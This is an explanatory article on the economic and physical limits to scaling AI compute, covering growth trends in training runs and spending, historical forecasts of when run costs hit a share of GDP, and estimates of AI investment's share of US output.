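# Economic and physical limits on the scaling of AI compute

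## What is being scaled, and what "infeasible" means

Compute is the amount of computation that goes into building or running an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Developers use compute for training runs, which produce models, and for inference, the work a finished model does when it answers requests or carries out tasks. Both take place on specialised chips in large data centres. Since 2010, developers have increased the compute in their largest training runs by a factor of four to five every year, according to *AI in 2030*, a study by the research organisation Epoch AI. Money, electricity and factory capacity cannot multiply at that pace indefinitely. Researchers who study the limits of scaling try to work out at what point growth has to slow and which shortage will slow it first.

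Developers buy more compute because it has improved their models. In a study commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argues from the history of the field that the methods that lasted were general ones that could use more computation, and that once performance on a task begins to rise with scale, it tends to keep rising predictably. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, agree that larger training runs still produce better models. They add that a growing part of recent progress comes after the initial training, for instance from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. This shifts some of the spending towards inference but does not reduce the total.

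Another obvious explanation for AI progress is algorithmic progress, which means better methods that reach the same performance with less compute. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) uses an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls by about two thirds a year. Epoch AI argues that researchers seem to need compute to develop new methods, so the two advance together, but it concedes that this is a key uncertainty. If methods can improve without ever-larger computers, a ceiling on spending matters much less.

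### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

"The cost of AI compute" may mean any of four things, and they can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

The cost of a training run can mean the purchase price of the chip cluster it runs on, or only the part of that price that the run uses up. If the trends in *AI in 2030* continue, the cluster for a leading model in 2030 would cost about $200 billion. Developing the model would cost billions, with the hardware cost spread over its useful life (the years in which a chip earns enough to be worth running). The second figure is lower because the chips are used for other work after the run ends. Laboratories also spend more of their research budget on experiments and other preparatory work than on the final run. Epoch AI estimates that such work took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and other laboratories show the same pattern.

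A company's yearly compute bill covers experiments, training runs and inference for customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for inference, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. Commitments to pay for compute in later years are separate from the yearly bill. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the company's amended share prospectus lists about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute. Those obligations run to 2045, so comparing them with one year's revenue makes no sense.

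Capital expenditure, or capex, is what companies spend on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, the few companies that own the biggest data centres: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. By Epoch AI's count, these five owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Aggregate capex was $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion the quarter before, as measured in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Most of a data centre's cost is up front. A site that draws one gigawatt (GW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

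Capex and compute bills overlap. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic use. When Amazon buys a chip and rents it to Anthropic, the chip appears once in Amazon's capex and then for years in Anthropic's compute bill, so adding the two counts the same chip twice.

The installed stock is all the AI chips in the world, whoever owns them. Because chips differ in power, Epoch AI converts them into "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip specified at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Between 12 and 16 million of them were probably running, depending on how long new chips wait for installation. The unit measures arithmetic but not memory, which is a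 weakness for inference because inference depends on both. According to figures in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### The compute identity

Spending and compute are linked by price-performance, the amount of computation that one dollar buys:

compute = dollars × price-performance

Because the right-hand side is a product, yearly growth factors multiply as well:

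growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

If developers want training runs to grow 5x a year and each dollar buys 1.4x as much computation as the year before, spending must grow by 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6x a year. More of the growth in compute would then come from higher spending than from cheaper chips. Over five years, compute would rise 3,125-fold and price-performance 5.4-fold, so spending would have to rise about 580-fold. The successor to a $1 billion cluster would cost about $580 billion.

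Longer runs reduce how fast spending on the cluster has to grow, since the same chips do more computation if they work for more days. If each year's run lasts 1.2x as long as the last, the cluster's cost has to grow by only 5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.2), or about 3.0x, per year. This saves money for a developer that buys its cluster, but not for one that rents by the hour, because it pays for the extra days. Runs also cannot keep lengthening at this rate for long, since a 100-day run would grow to a full year in about seven years.

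The factor of 1.4 is an assumption, and recent estimates are slightly lower. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that compute in the United States is growing about 3.1x a year and spending about 2.4x, which implies that compute per dollar is growing about 1.3x. Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips is also about 30% a year. At 1.3x, fivefold growth in compute requires 3.8x growth in spending. The price in the identity is the price buyers pay, which can rise. According to Epoch AI, renting a chip for an hour cost about 30% more in the spring of 2026 than at the start of the year. For a developer renting at those prices, the increase cancelled roughly a year of hardware improvement.

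### Growth in late 2026

The table gives the main trends as yearly factors. Most come from Epoch AI, including the power figures from its *AI data centers*. Where Epoch AI gives a doubling time, the yearly factor is calculated from it.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Recent level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of frontier training runs | 5x since 2020 (90% interval 4x–6x) | Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest known | Epoch AI |
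| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x since 2024 (doubling every 9 months) | – | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of the largest single data centre | 3.3x since August 2024 (doubling every 7 months) | 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Electric power of the largest single data centre | 2.3x since mid-2024 (doubling every 10 months) | – | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3x | about $50 billion planned for 2026 | Epoch AI |
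| Anthropic's compute spending | 4x | nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Epoch AI |
| US spending on AI compute | 2.4x, 2023 to 2025 | $219 billion in 2025 | Korinek and McKelvey |

Frontier training runs have grown about twice as fast as the supply of new AI chips. This has been possible because each run uses only a small share of the world's stock, about 2.5% in 2025 according to *AI in 2030*. If runs grow 5x a year while the stock grows 2.5x, that share doubles annually, and a single run would need every AI chip on Earth in a little over five years. Well before then, either the growth of training runs would have to slow to the pace of the chip supply, or the chip supply would have to grow faster.

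The same arithmetic applies to companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five labs with the most compute probably used less than half. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, the top two labs start with 20% and grow a third faster than everyone else. Their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, growth of 4x a year would require the industry's capex to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically by then.

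These shares are uncertain estimates. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts those figures into a 17-fold rise in computing power over two years. The other laboratories have published nothing comparable. The 90% interval for Google DeepMind is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between its laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products.

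The world's supply of new chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown more slowly ever since. The data since 2024 hint at a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find it statistically significant, and it may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Growth at single sites has not slowed in this way. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading machines had doubled every nine months, and Epoch AI's newer series on data centres gives a doubling time of seven months. The two series cover different machines, so the apparent acceleration may not be real. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site on Epoch AI's list of planned data centres, should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028 if the builders keep to schedule, which would mean a doubling about every eight months from May 2026.

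Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express's report on the company's filing. They grew 4.3x, close to Epoch AI's trend. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023.

Korinek and McKelvey convert estimates of the power that American AI data centres consume into hours of work for each type of chip, then multiply by that chip's hourly rent. This gives $36.9 billion of compute in 2023, $90.5 billion in 2024 and $219.2 billion in 2025. These figures are imputed rent, so they cover chips that a company owns and uses itself as well as chips it hires. Capex instead records the whole price of a chip in the year of purchase. They hold the rent of each chip type constant at the lowest contract rate they can find, so their series misses any change in what buyers pay for the same chip. Their alternative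 estimate, from worldwide chip sales, has spending growing 3.9x in 2024 and 2.7x in 2025, compared with about 2.5x and 2.4x in the power-based series. The larger gap in 2024 may partly reflect the wider geography of the sales data.

### Kinds of limit

Everyone agrees that such growth must slow eventually, but people disagree about which limit developers will reach first, known as the binding constraint. There are four kinds of limit, and "infeasible" means something different for each.

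In the broadest sense, growth in AI compute is infeasible when it would take too large a share of an economy's output. Resources used for data centres are unavailable for housing, consumption or other investment. Epoch AI estimates that AI capex was approaching 1% of world output in 2026, so a few more years of tripling would bring it close to this limit.

Long before that, the investment may fail to earn an adequate return because customers would not pay enough for the resulting AI to cover its cost, even though the economy could spare the money. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has committed to spend on compute.

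Financing is a separate limit, because builders need money years before the revenue arrives. They can fail to find a lender for a data centre that would eventually repay its cost, while enthusiastic investors sometimes fund capacity that never does. A financing limit may therefore bind earlier or later than the return would justify. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts the cost of the laboratories' planned deployments at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, which is far beyond their profits and may be more than they can raise themselves. Epoch AI nevertheless concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

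Finally, the chips, electricity or finished buildings may not exist in the necessary quantity, however much a buyer can spend. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to produce tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, was growing 3–4x a year while demand grew about 10x, though it warned that the two are difficult to compare directly.

Such a shortage mostly shows up as rationing and higher prices. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that in the spring of 2026 OpenAI dropped its Sora video model partly to free compute, and Anthropic began to meter use during weekday peak hours. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reported that later in the year Anthropic secured $5 billion of compute through short-term commitments, at a significantly higher cost than its multiyear contracts,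 and named this as a main cause of its third-quarter operating loss. Economists call the extra expense of expanding quickly instead of slowly an adjustment cost. A limit is hard only if no price would bring more supply in the time available. Otherwise, scarcity makes compute more expensive and reduces returns, because the same revenue has to cover a larger bill.

It also matters whether a limit applies to the level of something or to its rate of growth. A maximum share of output caps the level of spending. At growth of 3.6x a year, even a cap ten times as high would postpone the stop by less than two years. A shortage of factories limits how much can be added each year but may allow any level eventually. A cap on yearly spending would slow the growth of the chip stock over several years rather than stop it at once. The stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the industry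 added roughly 13 million. If it kept adding 13 million a year and retired none, the stock would still grow by about 67% in 2026, 40% in 2027 and 29% in 2028. If chips also improved by 30% a year on the same flat budget, growth would be 87%, 60% and 49%.

Saying that a company cannot afford more compute is a stronger claim than saying that more compute is not worth buying. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that he would rather lose customers in the short term than bankrupt the company by overestimating demand. A company that holds back for that reason has the money to buy more compute but judges the risk too high. It can change its mind within a quarter if sales are better than expected, whereas a company that has exhausted its lenders must first convince someone else to fund it. A regulator's refusal is a third kind of limit. *AI in 2030* groups investor sentiment and tight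 regulation together as changes in how society coordinates AI development, which is reasonable for a forecast of whether the trend will hold. A study of limits has to separate them, because cheaper chips would help a company short of money and might persuade a cautious one, but would not help a company that had been refused permission to build.

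## Ceilings on the cost of a single training run

The oldest argument that growth in compute has to end is based on the cost of a single training run. The cost of the largest run multiplies every year, because developers increase its compute much faster than price-performance improves, while national output grows by only a few per cent. If no company or government will spend more than a certain share of that output on one run, the trend has to end no later than the date when the cost reaches that share. Researchers have been calculating this date since 2018, and their results range from 2023 to the 2040s.

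### Calculating the date

Call the present cost of the largest run c, the ceiling C and the yearly growth factor g. After T years the run costs c × g^T. Setting this equal to C and taking logarithms gives the time left:

T = ln(C ÷ c) ÷ ln(g)

If the largest run costs $1 billion and the ceiling is 1% of US gross domestic product (GDP), or about $310 billion, the cost can rise 310-fold. If compute grows 5x a year and price-performance 1.4x, the cost grows about 3.6x a year and reaches the ceiling in ln(310) ÷ ln(3.6), or about 4.5 years. If the cost instead grows 2.5x a year, close to the recent growth of US spending on AI compute, it takes 6.3 years. The table shows how this time changes with the ceiling and the growth rate.

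| Growth in cost per year | Years to $31 billion (0.1% of GDP) | Years to $310 billion (1%) | Years to $3.1 trillion (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 7.3 | 12.2 | 17.1 |
| 2.5x | 3.7 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| 3.6x | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.3 |

Doubling the ceiling adds only about half a year at 3.6x growth. Similarly, if today's run costs $2 billion instead of $1 billion, costs reach the ceiling about half a year sooner. The growth rate has much more influence. A cost that grows 3.6x a year takes as long to reach 10% of GDP as a cost that grows 2.5x a year takes to reach 1%. Two forecasters who disagree tenfold about what society would pay can therefore predict closer dates than two who disagree about how fast costs are rising.

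The ceiling rises as the economy grows. If output grows 3% a year, ln(g) in the formula becomes ln(g) − ln(1.03). This delays reaching the ceiling by about five weeks when g is 3.6, and by about a year and a half when g is 1.4. Runs can keep growing after reaching the ceiling, but at the much slower pace that economic growth and cheaper chips allow.

### Forecasts that assumed very fast growth

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had been doubling every three and a half months. It rose 300,000-fold in six years, from the image-recognition network AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could pay for this growth. Compute was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of a computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, depending on whether the long-run or the recent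 trend was used. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including the experiments that preceded the final run. He set the ceiling at $200 billion, about 1% of US GDP, because the US government had spent a similar share on the Manhattan Project. The cost could rise 20,000-fold before reaching that ceiling, which would take five to six years and end the trend in 2023 or 2024. Private companies such as Amazon and Google, with research budgets of around $20 billion each, would reach their ceiling in 3.5 to 4.5 years. If specialised chips made compute a thousand times cheaper, on top of the normal improvement, the government would reach its ceiling three to four years later. Overall, Carey estimated that the trend could last another 3.5 to 10 years. For it to last much longer than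 a decade, economic output would have to grow tenfold or more every year.

Carey's conversion mistakenly uses 0.97 as the yearly growth in powers of ten. Compute that grows tenfold every 0.97 years grows by 1.03 powers of ten a year. At that rate, the $200 billion run arrives after 4.5 to 5.5 years. The half-year correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for another five years on proven hardware. By Carey's figures, private companies would have dropped out before then, and the government could have kept up for about one year more.

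In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology repeated the exercise, using a doubling time of 3.4 months and the price at which Google rented out its own AI chips. At that price, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, would have cost $1.65 million to train on chips running constantly at full speed. They thought $4.6 million was more realistic but kept the low estimate to avoid exaggerating the problem. A model on the trend line would have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than the GDP of the United States by June 2026.

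Cheaper compute hardly changed the projected date. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, the cost would pass GDP in November 2026 instead of June. Doubling every two years would delay this to May 2027. At constant prices the cost grows almost twelvefold a year, so even a large saving delays the date by only a few months. Lohn and Musser did not expect anyone to spend such sums. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might already have broken.

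### Forecasts that assumed slower growth

Ajeya Cotra reached a much later date from nearly the same ceiling. Her 2020 report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy estimated when a developer could afford the compute to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an enormous effect on the economy. She capped the cost of a single run at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, again by comparison with past megaprojects. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains how Cotra projected spending over time below that cap.

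Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to double about every six months, reaching $1 billion in 2025. For later years, she worked backwards from what a company could raise. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, according to passages from her report quoted by Hadshar. Cotra thought that a large technology company might also borrow 10 to 50% of its market value for a sufficiently promising project, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. She guessed that by 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions on a project to train a transformative model. The whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, might cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for the final run, which left about $100 billion for that run.

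To grow from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040, spending must double roughly every 2.3 years, which Cotra rounded to two. Some copies of her model use 2 years and others 2.5. She applied the two-year figure up to 2040, after which she expected growth to slow until spending rose only as fast as the economy. Hadshar uses 2.5 years for the whole period from 2025, and Cotra confirmed that this made sense. If the ceiling is $310 billion and rises 3% a year, spending reaches it in about 2043 when doubling every two years, and in about 2048 when doubling every 2.5 years.

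*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) estimates how much computation similar ceilings would buy. Its budgets for a large future run range from $1 billion, about the annual operating cost of the Large Hadron Collider, to $100 billion, on the scale of a wartime or space-race programme. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and the paper estimates that this could rise to between 10¹⁹ and 10²³ over the following 20 to 50 years. The largest runs would then use between 10²⁸ and 10³⁴ FLOP. Four of the six orders of magnitude in that range come from the price of compute and two from the budget.

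A more statistical forecast came from Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). It covers 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022 and estimates the cost of the chips that each final run used up:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed per dollar × share of peak speed achieved × useful life)

The study assumes that chips ran at 35% of their peak speed and that their owners replaced them after two years. Under these assumptions, training costs grew about 3.1x a year. The most expensive run in the data, Google's Minerva of mid-2022, cost $3.27 million. A run costing 1% of US GDP in 2021, or $233 billion, would be about 70,000 times as expensive. If costs kept growing at the same rate, they would reach that level in 2032, about ten years after Minerva.

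The growth rate depends heavily on which systems are counted. Among the 25 largest since late 2015, costs grew 1.6x a year, which puts the ceiling in 2047. Much of the difference comes from AlphaGo Zero, an extreme outlier near the start of the period that makes later records look small. Epoch AI's best guess combined the data with a judgement that growth would slow. In that forecast, costs start at $380 million in 2025, grow 1.6x a year and reach $233 billion in 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062. The study also gives the forecast its author would have made without deferring to other people's views, in which costs start at $200 million, grow 2x a year and reach the ceiling in 2036.

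The lowest forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest organised by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its 169 participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The organisers asked them how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster expected spending to be $35 million in 2024 and then to double every 8.4 years, which implies only about $300 million in 2050. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Slower growth in spending contributed more to that shift than any other input.

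### The forecasts against events

The trend that Carey and OpenAI described had already broken by the time Lohn and Musser extrapolated it. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2017, and GPT-3 used about 3.1 × 10²³ in 2020. That is less than one doubling in over two and a half years, while the trend implied about nine. Lohn and Musser describe the 3.4-month doubling as more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, but by their own figures GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted for its release date. Growth in the cost of the most expensive runs also stalled. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaGo Zero's final run cost $1.5 million, a record that stood for about four years.

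Carey was therefore right that the growth could not last, but the ceiling did not cause it to end. The growth ended when runs cost a few million dollars, tens of thousands of times less than the $200 billion ceiling. Companies could easily have paid for the next few doublings but did not, at least not immediately. The ceiling gives only the latest date at which the trend can end, and the trend can end much earlier, as it did here.

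Some tournament participants read Carey's calculation differently. Hadshar quotes one team that argued for a low forecast by citing the calculation that, on the old trend, a run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, which was beyond the budget of even the biggest companies. This is a good reason to doubt tenfold growth every year but a poor reason to expect almost no growth, because a run could still become thousands of times more expensive before it reached Carey's ceiling. Other teams argued that costs had been stuck near $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets and that developers were running short of text to train on.

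Developers seldom disclose what a run costs, but Epoch AI's 2023 method gives a rough figure for 2025. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose xAI had done all of it on H100 chips bought for $33,000 each, at 16-bit precision, which is common in training and runs at half the chip's 8-bit speed. If the chips run at 35% of peak speed and last two years, a dollar buys 6.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the run costs about $750 million. If they last four years, it costs about $380 million. These figures leave out electricity, networking and buildings, so the full cost would be higher. Anthropic spent an estimated $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025, which suggests an upper limit on what a company of its size could spend on a single run.

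The table compares this with the forecasts. Where a source gives no figure for 2025, the last column shows one calculated from that source's starting cost and growth rate.

| Forecast | Starting cost | Growth per year | Ceiling reached | Cost implied for mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey | $10 million, 2018 | 5–8x | $200 billion in 2023–2024 | over $1 trillion |
| Lohn and Musser | $450 million, end of 2021 | about 12x | US GDP in June 2026 | over $2 trillion |
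| Epoch AI, extrapolation | $3.27 million, mid-2022 | 3.1x | $233 billion in 2032 | about $100 million |
| Epoch AI, best guess | $380 million, 2025 | 1.6x | $233 billion in 2040 | $380 million |
| Cotra | $1 billion, 2025 | 1.3–1.4x | 1% of GDP in 2043–2048 | $1 billion |
| Tournament superforecasters | $35 million, 2024 | 1.1x | – | under $40 million |
| Estimate for Grok 4 | – | – | – | $380–750 million |

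Carey, Lohn and Musser presented their paths as unsustainable, so the trillions in the last column are not forecasting errors. Among forecasts of actual spending, Cotra's and Epoch AI's best guess came closest. Cotra was partly lucky, because in 2022 she lowered her estimate of the chance of a $1 billion run by 2025. The superforecasters answered two years after her but were too low by a factor of ten or more. Hadshar noted in 2023 that the largest run had already exceeded their forecast for 2024. Metaculus, a forecasting website, later settled one of the yearly questions in *What will the most expensive AI training run be* at $178 million, five times the superforecasters' figure.

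Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress in the tournament's other questions on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* highlights four of these, on benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, though many of those questions concerned things that change slowly, which favours such a rule. For training costs, extending the trend from Minerva gives about $100 million for 2025, which is also too low but much closer to the actual figure than the superforecasters' median.

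A forecast that was right about 2025 could still be wrong about the date of the ceiling, which depends on later growth. Cotra and Epoch AI both expected growth to slow to between 1.3x and 1.6x a year from about 2025, but so far the compute budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic are still growing 3x to 4x a year. If the cost of the largest run grew 2.5x to 3.6x a year from $750 million in mid-2025, it would reach $310 billion between the start of 2030 and early 2032. The compute forecast in *Fermi estimate of future training runs* also looks too slow. If training compute grew 5x a year, the largest run would pass 10²⁸ FLOP within two years of Grok 4. That is the bottom of the forecast's range for 20 to 50 years ahead, and a run of that size would cost roughly $10 billion.

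### How firm the premises are

Cotra's cap of one per cent of US GDP is a convention taken from a few historical programmes. Critics pointed out that the companies that train large models sell to the whole world and might measure their budgets against the world economy, which is about four times as large. Cotra replied that she had considered this but kept national GDP because it offered more precedents. She expected coordination across the world to remain weaker than within a single nation, so she would have wanted to use a smaller percentage with world GDP. A fourfold higher ceiling would take four more years to reach at her doubling time of two years, but only about 13 months more at growth of 3.6x a year.

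Cotra also suggested setting the limit by estimating the profit from a transformative model and working out how much a rational company would invest to get it. A company that expected enough revenue could justify spending well over 1% of GDP on a run. She thought companies were more likely to fall short of the rational amount than to exceed it, because they might be unable to raise the capital.

The ceiling is in dollars, and part of every dollar is the seller's profit. Epoch AI found that the data-centre chips in its sample offered about 2.5 times less performance per dollar than the average graphics processor, and attributed the gap to a large premium that Nvidia charged. Carey assumed that computing in Google's cloud cost outsiders about ten times what it cost Google. A government with the power to set prices, or a company that makes its own chips, could therefore get more compute from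 the same budget. But this saving can be made only once, and at 3.6x annual growth, a tenfold saving postpones the ceiling by 1.8 years. Even if Nvidia could sell a $33,000 H100 for $1,500, roughly the price of a gaming card with a processor of similar size, the delay would be 2.4 years. That comparison overstates the possible saving, because the H100 has much more expensive memory. Margins can also rise when chips are scarce, which makes the ceiling arrive sooner.

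The formula also depends on whether the ceiling applies to the part of the chips' value that the run uses up or to the price of the whole cluster. A 100-day run on chips with a two-year life uses up about 14% of their price, so the cluster costs about seven times as much as the run. Someone has to pay for the whole cluster before training starts. If both costs grow 3.6x a year, the cluster's price reaches a given ceiling about a year and a half before the run's cost does. The $200 billion cluster that Epoch AI projects for 2030 would cost about 0.7% of today's US GDP.

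Tripling spending on a training run may be harder from $100 billion than from $1 billion, but a forecast with a constant growth factor treats the two steps as equally easy. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives a reason to expect a difference, although it discusses the hardware for running AI across the whole economy, a much larger task than training one model. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought production would be easy if this hardware took about 100,000 silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, but that the necessary investment would be nearly impossible if it took a billion, especially with an uncertain return. They gave a 46% chance that the world would expand chip and power production enough by 2043, assuming that the software, affordable hardware and robots already existed.

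A developer can pay for a small run from its existing budget and use chips that factories already make, but a large run requires new factories and new investors, so g in the formula falls as the cost rises. Suppose that costs grow 3.6x a year up to $10 billion, 2.5x from there to $100 billion, and 1.5x above that. Starting from $1 billion, the run reaches $310 billion after 7.1 years, instead of 4.5 at a constant 3.6x, and the final tripling takes longer than either of the two tenfold rises before it. Nobody has measured how quickly growth would slow, because no single run has come near these levels. Cotra and Epoch AI put the start of the slowdown at $1 billion or less, which the past year's spending does not support.

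A ceiling of 1% of US GDP on a single run is also more generous than it appears, because the historical programmes that inspired it were whole projects and a final training run is only part of one. Using Cotra's ratio of 2 to 10 between the cost of a project and the cost of its final run, the project around a $310 billion run would cost between $620 billion and $3.1 trillion, or 2 to 10% of GDP. If the 1% limit instead applies to the project, the run itself can cost only $31 billion to $155 billion, which a $1 billion run growing 3.6x a year would reach in 2.7 to 3.9 years. Total AI spending also includes other developers' projects and all the inference for customers. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate for all AI compute in the United States in 2025 was $219 billion, less than the cost of the $310 billion run alone. AI spending as a whole would therefore reach any given share of GDP well before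 the largest training run did.

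## How large a share of GDP the build-out can take

Published figures for AI's current share of US GDP run from 0.8% to 4%, and a prominent projection for the years to 2032 averages 3.6%. The figures differ mostly because they include different things.

Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that AI infrastructure built inside the United States took about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. This covers data-centre construction, networking equipment and computers. National statistics do not separate AI servers from office computers, so Epoch AI, which published the estimate, extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending to the present and attributes any spending above it to AI. If businesses have bought fewer office computers to pay for AI, this method undercounts AI spending. With ordinary computers included, the share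 is 1.5%, up from an average of about 0.7% in 2015–2022.

The share is higher when calculated from company accounts. *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts the five hyperscalers' capex for the same quarter at 2% of GDP, up from 1% a year earlier. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports the same share from the research firm TS Lombard, which expects the United States to account for more than 80% of a projected $800 billion of worldwide spending on AI and data centres in 2026.

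The economist Jason Furman uses a much wider category, information-processing equipment and software, which made up 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also find a share of about 4% for a similar category in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*.

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projected in March that investment in American data centres would average 2.8% of GDP from 2025 to 2032. By September he had raised the projection to 3.6%, as CNA reports.

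| Share of US GDP | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | First quarter of 2026 | Data-centre construction, networking and above-trend computer purchases in the US | Juniewicz |
| 1.5% | First quarter of 2026 | The same, plus ordinary business computers | Juniewicz |
| 2% | First quarter of 2026 | All capex of five hyperscalers, in any country and for any purpose | Klein |
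| 2% | 2026, forecast | AI and data-centre infrastructure in the US | Roeloffs |
| 4% | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment and all business software in the US | Fortune |
| 2.8% | Average for 2025–2032, projected in March 2026 | US data centres, their hardware and their power connections | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| 3.6% | Average for 2025–2032, projected in September 2026 | US data centres and related infrastructure | CNA |

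### Spending abroad, software and imports

Hyperscalers build data centres all over the world, so dividing their total capex by American GDP overstates what the American economy provides. Epoch AI assumes for its networking estimate that about 70% of the spending takes place in the United States. Applying that share to all hyperscaler capex would reduce the 2% to 1.4%. Much of the gap between 1.4% and 0.8% is probably land, computers the companies would have bought without the boom, and spending unrelated to AI.

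Capex also omits some AI spending. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, warn that hyperscalers lease a growing number of data centres. When another company owns the building, the building's cost does not appear in the hyperscaler's capex.

Software accounts for most of the 4%. American businesses invest roughly three times as much in software as in computers, and they were buying large amounts of it long before the AI boom. The equipment part of the category also includes medical instruments, photocopiers and printers (ING, 2026). Including software makes sense when estimating how much technology adds to economic growth, but it is misleading when estimating how much an economy can spend on compute, because writing software takes programmers rather than chips, electricity or buildings.

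Imports affect growth differently from spending. The national accounts define GDP as

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If an American company buys a $3 million rack of servers assembled in Mexico, investment rises by $3 million, imports rise by $3 million and GDP stays the same. Carpinelli and colleagues find that technology investment added more than one percentage point to annualised US growth in the first quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, and almost 0.3 points after. Over the first nine months of that year, it contributed about 20% of growth. Furman's widely quoted figure of 92%, for the first half of the year, does not subtract imports. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* reports a Federal Reserve estimate that AI-related spending accounted for 20% of GDP, but that figure is plausible only as a share of growth in GDP.

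All the shares in the table include imported equipment. Both the total and the domestic part matter for a ceiling on spending, because buyers have to fund the total, and the domestic part determines how much American labor and material the build-out takes from other uses.

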